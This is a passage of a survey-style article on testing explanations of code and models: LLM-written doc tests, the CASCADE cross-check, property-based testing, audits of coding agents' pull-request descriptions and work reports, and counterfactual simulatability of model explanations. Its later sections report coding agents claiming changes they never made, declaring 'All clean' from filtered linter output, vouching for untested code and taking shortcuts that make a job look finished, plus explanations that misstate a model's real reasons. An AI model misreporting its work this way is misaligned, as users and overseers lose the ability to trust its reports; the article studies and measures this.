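GPT-3 wrote a comment for a method that looks up a value in a table. According to the comment, the method returns null if the column is not recognised. The model turned this into a property and wrote a test that asks for a column called "UnknownCol". The test failed because the method threw an exception. From this failure, a developer learns which sentence is wrong and has a small program that proves it, whereas the older detectors only scored the comment as a whole.

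Some tests fail even though the comment is right. One test tried to read a file that did not exist, which left a necessary input empty and made nearly every test of that comment fail. Another comment only warned that a method was deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using it. The model invented the property that calling the method has no effect. The method still worked, so the test failed and counted against an accurate comment.

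### Turning passes and failures into a score

Because tests can be wrong, Kang and colleagues treated each result as evidence and combined the results using Bayes' rule. The method requires only that a test be more likely to pass if the comment is accurate than if it is inaccurate.

The odds that a comment is accurate are the probability that it is accurate divided by the probability that it is not. Each pass multiplies these odds by *p*₁/*p*₂, which is more than 1. Each failure multiplies them by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂), which is less than 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

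log(new odds) = log(prior odds) + passes × log(*p*₁/*p*₂) + failures × log((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂))

The prior odds are the same for every comment, so they don't affect the ranking. Dividing the rest by log(*p*₁/*p*₂) gives a simple score:

score = passes − *w* × failures, where *w* = −log((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂)) / log(*p*₁/*p*₂)

The weight *w* is the number of passes needed to cancel one failure. The paper prints the fraction for *w* upside down, but the error did not affect the results because the researchers set *w* directly instead of calculating it from the formula.

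Suppose that tests pass 80 per cent of the time for accurate comments and 60 per cent of the time for inaccurate ones, and that 80 per cent of comments are accurate, which makes the prior odds 4. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. After five passes and two failures, the odds are

4 × 1.33⁵ × 0.5² ≈ 4.2

This is a probability of about 81 per cent, almost the same as before the tests. Here *w* is 2.4, so the two failures cancel 4.8 of the five passes. (The upside-down fraction would give a weight of 0.4, and the same results would look like strong support for the comment.)

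In the experiment, the best results came with *w* above 10, where the number of failures largely decides the ranking and passes do little more than break ties. The formula can produce such a weight only if tests of accurate comments pass more than 91 per cent of the time. Kang and colleagues instead say the high weight worked best because one false statement made a whole comment inaccurate, however many true ones it contained.

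Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a comment states five properties, one of them false, and that each property has three tests. If every test works perfectly, 12 pass and three fail. The formula then raises the probability that the comment is accurate from 80 to 94 per cent, even though all three tests of the false property exposed it. The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that any test of an inaccurate comment is equally likely to fail, but the failures cluster on the false property. Judging each property separately would avoid the problem and give the developer a more useful answer.

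The researchers evaluated the score by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Document testing reached 0.67 at best, after the researchers excluded comments whose errors did not concern behaviour.

At one cut-off, filtering by the score removed 46 per cent of the inaccurate comments and kept 72 per cent of the accurate ones. If a third of 100 comments were inaccurate, the filter would discard about 15 inaccurate comments and 19 accurate ones, and the share of inaccurate comments would fall only from 33 per cent to 27 per cent. The score is therefore too weak to filter comments automatically. The individual failed tests are more useful than the score if someone reviews them.

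### Checking the tests against a second version of the code

A developer who has to inspect many false alarms will soon stop looking. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) is designed to remove most of these false alarms automatically. Like the earlier technique, it has a language model list the behaviours described in a method's documentation and write tests for them. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the method from the documentation, without seeing the original body. CASCADE then runs the same tests on both versions.

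| Existing code | Regenerated code | What CASCADE concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The test gives no sign of a problem |
| Fail | Fail | The test is probably wrong, so ignore it |
| Fail | Pass | The documentation and the existing code probably disagree |
| Pass | Fail | The regenerated code is probably wrong, so report nothing about this method |

CASCADE reports an inconsistency only if at least one test fails on the existing code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

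One real case was `startsWithAny`, a method in a widely used Java library that checks whether a text begins with any of several prefixes. According to its documentation, the method ignored capitalization. A test based on this would check that "HELLO World!" matches the prefix "hell". The test fails on the existing code, which does distinguish capitals, but passes on code written from the documentation, so CASCADE reports an inconsistency. The developers later corrected the documentation by changing one word. When Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini directly whether this method contained an inconsistency, it usually answered no. The letters are compared in another method, several calls away.

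A test might wrongly require the text to begin with all of the prefixes. Given "hello world!" and the prefixes "h", "he" and "world", this test would expect false. Both versions return true, so the test fails on both and CASCADE ignores it. Kiecker and colleagues print the example with a capital H. The existing code then finds no match and returns false, so the wrong test passes. The new code returns true, so the test fails, and CASCADE misses a real inconsistency because it reports nothing about the method.

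To evaluate the tool, the researchers searched the histories of Java projects for changes in which developers had corrected false documentation. They found 71 cases that they could still run, and paired each with its corrected version. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the tests and the new code. The full tool was right in 88 per cent of its reports (a precision of 0.88) and found 21 per cent of the inconsistencies (a recall of 0.21). Asking the model directly, even with a vote over four differently worded questions, never gave a precision above 0.61.

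The second version of the code accounts for most of that precision. When CASCADE reported every method with a failing test, it made 41 correct reports and 27 false ones. With the full cross-check, it made 15 correct and two false.

The loss of 26 correct reports is less serious than it looks. Without the cross-check, CASCADE still flagged nearly half of the 41 methods after the developers had corrected the documentation. Many of the original test failures must therefore have come from faulty tests that happened to be run on methods with a real inconsistency.

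### Why precision falls when errors are rare

Half of the methods in that comparison had false documentation, which would be very unusual in a real project. When Kiecker and colleagues added more consistent methods, so that only a tenth of the cases were inconsistent, CASCADE's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.39. It fell because there were many more consistent methods to flag by mistake. CASCADE's recall was still 0.21, and it still flagged only a small share of the consistent methods.

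Across all 814 consistent methods, CASCADE produced 31 false alarms, a rate of 3.8 per cent. These rates give a rough idea of what to expect from 1,000 methods:

| Inconsistent methods in 1,000 | Correct reports | False alarms | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 105 | 19 | 85% |
| 100 | 21 | 34 | 38% |
| 10 | 2 | 38 | 5% |

A report from the tool multiplies the odds of an inconsistency by 0.21/0.038, or about 5.5. If one method in ten is inconsistent, a report raises the odds from 1:9 to about 5.5:9, so the method is still more likely to be consistent than not. The absence of a report lowers the probability of an inconsistency only from 10 per cent to about 8, because the tool misses most inconsistencies.

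The researchers also ran CASCADE on real projects in Java, C# and Rust, mostly with an older model, GPT-4o mini. In the nine projects for which they give counts, the tool examined 7,756 methods and made 74 reports, of which 30 were correct. They considered 17 of the correct reports too minor to pass on and sent the other 13 to the projects' maintainers. Ten have since been fixed. The false alarm rate was 0.6 per cent, much lower than in the benchmark, so the table above is too pessimistic for these projects. One possible reason for the lower rate is that CASCADE reports nothing when its tests do not compile, which may have happened more often with the older model.

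Sometimes the fault was in the code rather than the documentation. In Bogus, a C# library that generates sample data, one method is documented as returning a random whole number between a given minimum and maximum. When CASCADE tried very high minimums, a rounding error made the method crash.

### When the tests share the explanation's mistake

A test derived from a false comment should contain the comment's mistake. If the comment describes an exception that the code doesn't raise, the test must expect that exception, or running it could not expose the mistake. So it is fine in principle for the same model to write both the comment and the tests, as Kang and colleagues had it do.

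A model that misunderstands the code can still spoil the check by choosing inputs that don't reveal its mistake. For example, the inputs 10 and 0 would have hidden Gemma's mistake about `randomNum`, and a model with the same misunderstanding might well pick them. Ambiguous wording can also spoil the check, because the model may write a passing test for the meaning it intended while a programmer interprets the sentence differently and is misled.

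The check does not test the explanation at all if the model looks at the code and copies its behaviour into the expected result, because the test then compares the code with itself. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured a similar effect when models test programs. They collected solutions to programming tasks that contained hard-to-detect faults, and had five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write tests. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

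Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone detected 25 per cent of the faults, compared with 14 per cent for tests they wrote after seeing the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to check their own tests, did not eliminate this difference. When the models had the code, adding the task description improved detection by only about two percentage points, so they seem to have relied mainly on the code.

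Tests written from the description alone detected more faults than the other tests, even though they were often less likely to trigger the faulty behaviour, so the choice of inputs does not explain the difference. This suggests that the models that had seen the code often chose an input that triggered the fault but recorded the wrong answer as the expected one. Hiding the method body, as Kang and colleagues did, guards against this.

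CASCADE's cross-check deals with a different problem, which is tests that misread the documentation. A wrong test causes a false alarm only if the regenerated code contains the same mistake:

P(false alarm from a test) = P(the test is wrong and the existing code fails it) × P(the new code passes it, given that)

The same model writes the code and the tests from the same text, so their mistakes may not be independent. If they were, the second factor would usually be small, because there are many ways to misread a sentence and the code would have to misread it in the same way as the test. In the benchmark, 27 consistent methods had at least one failing test, and in three of them a failing test passed on the new code, so the second factor is roughly one in nine, counted by method.

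Kiecker and colleagues found that in both false alarms that remained with the full tool, the tests and the new code were based on the same false assumption about something the documentation left open. Most false alarms in the real projects had a similar cause. The cross-check therefore removes most of the random mistakes but not those shared by the tests and the new code. Using a different model to write the new code might help, but two models can default to the same natural reading of a vague sentence.

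A wrong guess shared by CASCADE's tests and code can sometimes reveal an omission in the documentation. In RustQuant, a Rust library for finance, a function called `set_value` stores a new value and returns the difference from the old one, but the documentation did not mention the difference. CASCADE's tests and code both assumed that the function would return the new value, which led to a report. Nothing in the documentation was false, but most programmers would probably have made the same assumption, and the maintainers fixed the omission.

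### Results with a current model

None of these checks can find a mistake that the code and its explanation share. If a model has misunderstood a request, finding the mistake requires a statement of what the user wanted.

In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to test how much such a statement adds. They had Opus use property-based tests to look for bugs in 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. In one version, Opus wrote down rules from the requirements before it opened the code, then used the code to find inputs that might break them. In the other, it had only the code, including any comments. This second version follows *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), whose agent looks for properties "the code claims to have".

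The two versions found 169 different bugs in total. Both found 70 of these, the version with the requirements found another 56, and the version with only the code found the other 43. The code was better for finding crashes from badly formed inputs, which requirements rarely mention, while the requirements were better for finding features that worked consistently but wrongly.

One bug shows why the source of the expected answer matters. In a chat application, a member with permission to remove others could remove anyone who did not outrank them. The application implemented this rule twice, once to decide whether to show the "kick" button and once to carry out the removal. For two members of equal rank, it hid the button but allowed the removal. Both versions of the tests detected the mismatch. According to the requirements, the application should have shown the button. Without the requirements,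 Opus proposed changing the removal to match the button, which would have made the test pass but blocked a removal that the requirements allow.

False alarms were much rarer than in the older experiments. In the version with requirements, a reviewer linked 193 of the 204 failing tests to a real bug. The reviewer was also Opus 5, but the researchers checked 25 of the bugs by hand and agreed that all were valid. False alarms were rarer partly because Opus had to examine each failure before reporting it and ask whether anyone had actually claimed that the code had the property being tested. That check would have caught GPT-3's invented rule about deprecated methods. The applications also had nearly seven bugs each, which helped for the same reason that CASCADE did better when half of the methods were inconsistent.

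Shukla and colleagues ran a second comparison that is closer to testing documentation. They used 40 Python libraries into which other researchers had inserted 365 bugs, and gave both versions of the agent the libraries' documentation as well as the code. The version that started from the documentation found 88 per cent of the bugs, and the other found 85 per cent. CASCADE's recall of 21 per cent is not directly comparable, because CASCADE looked for real mistakes that developers had made in documentation, and it could not investigate and revise its tests in the same way. Still, Opus 5 can evidently turn most of a library's documentation into tests that work.

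Both comparisons assume that the document is right and the code may be wrong. The same agent could also look for false explanations, but these experiments did not measure how well it would find them.

Tests derived from an explanation also miss whatever the explanation leaves out. In one of the 25 applications, a site for storing code, two people who saved changes at the same moment could both receive confirmation even though one of the changes was lost. One requirement was that saved history is never overwritten, and a test based on it found the bug. The version without the requirements also tested simultaneous actions, but only where the code's documentation described them as safe. The function that saved changes had no docstring, so this version did not test simultaneous saves.

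## What coding agents say about their own changes

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. When it finishes, it usually reports what it changed and whether the change works. Document testing and CASCADE tested descriptions of code in experiments, whereas agents write these reports in everyday work. Several studies from 2026 compare the reports with what the agents did.

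Agents often deliver their work as a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code. It contains a title, a description and a diff, which lists the lines to add and remove. The project's maintainers then merge the change or close the request. Unlike a docstring, which only describes code, a pull request's description may also report events that leave no trace in the code, such as running the tests.

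### How often the description and the change disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They gave each one a consistency score from 0 to 1, made up of three parts:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of code changed. The file-type part measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among those that changed. The task-type part measures whether the wording matches the request's label, such as "bug fix". Gong and colleagues flagged a request as strongly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61. A zero for file types is enough to flag a request, because the other two parts add up to at most 0.6, while a request with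 a zero for only one of the other parts can still score up to 0.7.

The score doesn't depend on whether the code works, so a description of a bug fix can get full marks even if the bug is still there.

Two of the researchers labelled 600 descriptions by hand to test the score. Its precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548, which corresponds to 31 flagged descriptions, including 23 of the 42 that were clearly misaligned. In the full set, the score flagged 406 requests, or 1.7 per cent, but the true share of misaligned descriptions is probably higher. About 3 per cent of the descriptions that the score did not flag in the labelled sample were misaligned, and a similar rate among the other 22,841 requests would add more than 700 cases. This estimate is rough because the sample was not a simple random one.

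The rates varied about twentyfold between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
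| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Gong and colleagues labelled another 374 flagged requests, which gave them 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly misaligned. In 45.4 per cent of these, the agent claimed changes that it had not made. In 22.0 per cent it left out significant changes, and in 18.8 per cent it wrote only placeholder or boilerplate text. The 45.4 per cent figure would probably be lower in a random sample of bad descriptions, because the score detects mentions of files that did not change.

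Some of the changes that were described but never made may have been plans. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]", for work in progress. If an agent opens a pull request, describes what it intends to do and then stops, the description is false, but a reviewer can see the problem in seconds.

### Why the acceptance rates do not show cause

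Maintainers accepted 28.3 per cent of the flagged requests and 80.0 per cent of the rest. This difference is weak evidence that false descriptions put reviewers off, because Copilot produced more than half of the flagged requests, and maintainers accepted only 8 of its 234 flagged requests. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62 and 82 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 52 points to 20.

Unfinished work could explain much of this gap, since an agent that stops early leaves a description that doesn't match the diff and a change that nobody wants to merge. Flagged requests also received fewer comments, an average of 0.37 against 0.64. If reviewers had been catching false statements and objecting to them, these requests would probably have received more.

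The association remained when Gong and colleagues used regression to control for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Regression cannot control for unmeasured factors, such as whether the code worked. Gong and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and do not claim that the descriptions caused the rejections.

### What text similarity misses

Two other studies used the same collection of pull requests, which dates from before August 2025, to compare agents with people. Both relied mainly on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. A similarity near 1 means two lists are nearly proportional.

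In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged pull requests from agents and 5,081 from people. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one embedding model, and 0.83 and 0.78 with another. They judged the agents' descriptions "generally coherent" with the code, but they studied only merged pull requests, which would exclude 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged. They also did not measure the similarity between descriptions and unrelated diffs, so it is hard to know whether 0.94 is high.

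Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that people described whole pull requests slightly better than agents did, with a median similarity of 0.88 against 0.86. Agents did better on commit messages, the short notes for each saved step of the work, at 0.72 against 0.68. But the measure for whole requests compares the description with the commit messages, not the code, so an agent that repeats a false claim in both can still score high. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that similarity may not fully capture factual correctness.

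Gong and colleagues tried a different embedding model as a detector, but it did badly, with an F1 score of 0.15 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). The published rates imply that it flagged about 400 of the 600 labelled descriptions, including 33 of the 42 misaligned ones. Only 8.3 per cent of its flags were correct, compared with the 7 per cent expected from picking descriptions at random.

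Similarity mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. A failed fix for a crash is as much about the crash as a successful one, and the two diffs may differ by a single character. Similarity also can't show whether an agent ran the tests, because neither the description nor the diff records that.

### Sorting the statements in a description

A better check starts by asking what evidence could contradict each statement. Suppose an agent opens a pull request with this change to a Python function, where `+` marks the new lines:

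```
 def average_price(prices):
+    if prices == []:
+        return 0
     return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

The description is "Fixes the crash on empty input. Added tests. All tests pass. Cleaner design." The diff also includes a new test that calls `average_price([])` and expects 0. The agent's log of its commands and their output shows that it ran only the file containing this test, although the project has 40 test files.

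| Statement | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Added tests" | Read the diff | True: it contains a new test |
| "Fixes the crash on empty input" | Run the old and new code | True for an empty list, false for an empty tuple |
| "All tests pass" | Read the log | Unsupported: the agent ran one file of 40 |
| "Cleaner design" | No check until someone defines "cleaner" | Untestable |

The statement about the crash implies two predictions, that the old code crashes on empty input and that the new code doesn't. The first is correct, because the old code divides by the length of the list, which is zero when the list is empty. The second holds for `[]`, where the new code returns 0, but not for an empty tuple. A tuple is like a list that a program can't change, and in Python an empty tuple does not equal an empty list. The call `average_price(())` therefore skips the new lines and crashes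 as before. The agent's own test doesn't reveal this because the only empty input it tries is a list.

Reading the diff shows that a test exists, but not that it tests the fix. To check that, a reviewer can run the new test on the old code, where it should fail. A test of `average_price([5])` would pass on both versions, so it wouldn't show whether the crash was fixed.

"All tests pass" could mean that the tests would pass now or that the agent ran them and saw them pass. Someone deciding whether to merge cares more about whether they pass now, and can check by running all 40 files. Checking whether the agent saw them pass requires the log, which must show that it ran all 40 after its last edit. If the files pass but the agent hadn't run them all, it was right by luck, and its next such claim deserves no more trust.

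"Cleaner design" is too vague to disprove. A reviewer who took it to mean fewer lines would find it false, because the function is two lines longer, but the agent could reasonably reply that it meant something else.

### False reports in recordings of agents at work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 work reports with the agents' earlier actions and the results. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and agents. In 162 reports, or 37 per cent, the researchers found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. Judging by the accuracy figures for their automated detector, about one claim in five was of this kind.

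Some of the unsupported claims may have been true. But Yang and colleagues could not restore the original projects and run the code, so they would have missed false claims that only a new run could expose.

To examine the errors more closely, the researchers collected 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. In 69 per cent of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Users have to notice an error before they can object, so this set probably over-represents errors that are easy to notice.

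The cases show why each kind of statement needs its own check. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but a reader could see in the file that it had added only supporting code in one of them. Another tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that the plugin should start normally. Running the plugin exposed the error when it hung on the user's next attempt.

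A third agent reported "All clean" after running a tool that checks code for errors. The agent had filtered the tool's output down to one line, which gave the number of files checked and ended "No fixes applied". The tool can print that line even when it has found errors, so the filtered output showed only that the check had run. A later check found an error.

Checking some claims requires evidence from outside both the diff and the log. One agent wrote a fix, pushed it to a branch and said it was "already on that PR". The project's history showed that the maintainers had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged code did not include it.

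Explanations of causes, such as why an audio player is silent, made up part of another 12 per cent of the claims. In the audio player case, the agent blamed one component without isolating it from the others. Testing such an explanation means changing only the suspected cause, as in the renaming test for Gemma.

A model can do much of the comparison with the record. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check the claims in each report using their list of common errors. It found 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, with 91 per cent precision. When they only asked the same model to find such claims, it found 60 per cent, with 79 per cent precision. The forum post *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a similar procedure. It also covers errors that appear in the log but not in the agent's summary, which a check of the agent's statements alone would miss.

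### Why other measurements give lower rates

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, an automated classifier found that the model's final report contradicted its actions in 0.18 per cent of training episodes. In the same training environments, the rate was 0.59 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and between 0.16 and 0.30 per cent for more recent ones.

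These figures are far below 37 per cent partly because they count something different. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, so it probably wouldn't flag an optimistic claim like the one about the plugin. Yang and colleagues counted a report if any of its claims failed, and the reports they used to test the detector averaged nearly six claims each. The tasks and the mix of models also differed. The figures of 0.59 and 0.18 per cent are therefore better evidence of improvement than of how often users receive a false report.

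*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) also found few flagrant cases. The researchers gave 14 agent set-ups small projects, each with a shortcut that would make the job look finished. Most set-ups had no runs out of 12 in which they took the shortcut and reported the job as done. However, an agent that did this one time in ten would have a 28 per cent chance of never doing it in 12 runs.

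Coding agents' false reports seem to occur mostly when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion.

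Yang and colleagues propose that agents state the evidence for each claim and what they have not checked. In the plugin case, the agent would have reported that the plugin started up with a mock client, but that it had not yet tested start-up in the real program. A reader can rerun the mock-client test almost like a doctest example, and the second statement shows which test to run next.

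## Experiments that predict a model's answers from its explanation

When a model explains its answer to a question, the explanation often implies how the model would answer other questions. A tester can ask those questions and see whether the answers match. This test is useful because there is usually no record to compare the explanation with, whereas a reviewer can compare a coding agent's report with the diff and the log.

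*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with birds. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. If it answers yes, the model is wrong about penguins, but the explanation still passes because the test checks whether it predicts the model's answers, not whether it is true.

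The question about penguins is a counterfactual, and the reader is acting as a predictor, a role that another language model can also take. Chen and colleagues used the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets a predictor forecast the target model's answers to counterfactuals. In one failure they found, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. That explanation implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered no when asked whether it was.

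### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten counterfactuals for each explanation. Predictors then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. Some explanations imply nothing about a question that looks related. "Omnivores can eat meat", for example, doesn't show whether the model thinks pigs can use chopsticks. The researchers dropped such questions and scored the rest:

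precision = answers forecast correctly / counterfactuals to which the explanation implies an answer

This measure differs from the precision of a bug detector such as CASCADE. An explanation could score high by implying answers only to near copies of the original question, so the researchers also measured generality. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of the remaining counterfactuals. "All birds can fly" is more general than "all eagles can fly" because it implies answers to more varied questions.

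The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. Precision was between 77 and 84 per cent on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, where guessing would give 50, and between 85 and 93 per cent on choosing the better of two replies to a post. To check the method, the researchers had each model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision on the yes-or-no questions fell from 83 to 38 per cent.

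People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Among explanations of the same answer or question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.01 to 0.02. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at nearly 0.4, so noise in the ratings can't fully explain the weak correlation with precision. This result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that human ratings measure only how convincing an explanation is. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations people approve of might not make the explanations more precise.

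### Why the score needs a baseline

Chen and colleagues considered a precision of 80 per cent low, but they did not measure how well the predictors would have done without the explanations. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of a set of questions correctly and the predictor knows every right answer. The predictor can correctly forecast 90 per cent of the model's answers without reading its explanations, by assuming that the model will always be right. An experiment can measure what the explanations add only if the predictor makes each forecast both with and without them.

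*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an early automated benchmark that makes this comparison. GPT-4 predicted the answers of two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It received ten of a model's answers to similar questions, with or without explanations, and estimated the probability that the model would answer yes to a new question.

The benchmark uses questions without a right answer, on topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas. Mills and colleagues wanted to avoid a problem they illustrate with calculus. A calculus lesson could help a weak predictor forecast the answers of a model that is good at calculus, even though the lesson contains nothing about the model. Comparing forecasts with and without the lesson would not reveal the problem, because the lesson would improve the forecasts.

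They scored forecasts by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between probabilities that is zero for a perfect forecast. The average was 0.10 for one target and 0.08 for the other without explanations, and 0.10 for both with the targets' own written explanations. Three other kinds of explanation, such as lists of the words that most influenced the answer, did no better overall.

GPT-4 could use a good explanation. Mills and colleagues replaced the target with a simple formula and wrote true descriptions of it themselves. A vague description reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and one that gave the formula's exact weights reduced it to 0.16. The failure with real models was therefore probably due to the explanations and not to GPT-4.

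### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations from newer models do help. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain, divides the improvement in the predictor's accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.33. The predictor made 30 errors in every 100 forecasts without the explanations and 20 with them, a reduction of one third. A rise from 90 to 93.3 per cent gives the same gain. A gain of 1 means that the explanations made every forecast correct, and a negative gain means that they made the forecasts worse.

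The experiment covered seven datasets and 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In six of the datasets, the target reads a short description of a person and makes a prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. Mayne and colleagues took 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each dataset. Each pair contains an original question and a counterfactual.

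Editing one feature of a case can make the case impossible. One earlier method changed a breast cancer patient's age and produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by taking counterfactuals from other rows of the same dataset. They grouped numbers such as ages into ranges, then chose rows that differed from the original in at most two features. They also required a mix of true outcomes among each row's neighbours. There was no such dataset for the dilemmas, so they generated scenarios and paired ones with the same kinds of people in different numbers.

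Five language models predicted the target model's answer to a counterfactual question, both with and without the explanation. Each also had the original question and the target's answer to it.

In one pair, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. In their explanations, GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the strongest reason, while Sonnet emphasised her low salary in an entry-level job, given her age and degree. The counterfactual employee had a postgraduate education and had been there for three to five years instead of two at most. GPT-5.2 changed its answer to no, while Sonnet still answered yes. All five predictors forecast both new answers correctly from each model's own explanation. They could not have predicted this difference from the original answers alone, because those were identical.

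### Results for 18 models

Explanations improved the predictors' average accuracy for every target model. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. It rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the proprietary ones. These are some of the results:

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
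|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Part of the gain came because the explanations made predictors less likely to forecast a change when the target's answer stayed the same. Without the explanation, they made this error in 17 to 39 per cent of such cases, depending on the predictor. With it, they did so in 12 to 20 per cent. A predictor that always forecast "no change" would never make this error, so its accuracy would be a useful further baseline. Most of the gain also remained when the explanation came from another model that had given the same answer, which bears on whether a model can explain its own behaviour better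 than other models can.

The gain varied widely between datasets, averaging 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the car dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4 per cent, so the predictors did worse with its explanations than without them. The gain also shrank when the researchers allowed counterfactuals to differ from the original in more features.

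Even a perfect explanation can't always produce a perfect forecast, because the target's answers vary from run to run. If a model answers yes to a question 80 per cent of the time, the best forecast is yes, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by running them repeatedly on the counterfactuals. A predictor that always gave the most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Those gains correspond to accuracies of roughly 94 and 97 per cent, up from baselines of about 71 per cent. Randomness accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

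### Explanations that misled every predictor

The last column of the table gives the rate of what Mayne and colleagues call "highly misleading" explanations, which was between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent for the ten models they list. The term is a little strong, because they included every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if the predictors would also have been wrong without it. Some of the cases may also come from chance changes in the target's answer.

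In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The car can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that both options killed four people, that swerving required an active manoeuvre, and that keeping to the current path is "generally preferred over swerving" into a crossing.

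In the counterfactual, the men and women swapped places. The stated rule has nothing to do with gender, so it implies the same choice, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also changed its choice, though its explanation had cited a principle of "not taking active measures" to harm others.

In both versions, GPT-5.2's choice killed the men and spared the women. A preference for sparing women would fit both answers, while the stated rule fits only one. But the researchers collected only one answer to each version, and a nearly indifferent model might have switched by chance. Running each version 30 times, as Karvonen and colleagues did with Gemma's parameter names, would separate these possibilities. If GPT-5.2 was nearly indifferent, its explanation was still misleading, because it gave a firm reason for a nearly random choice.

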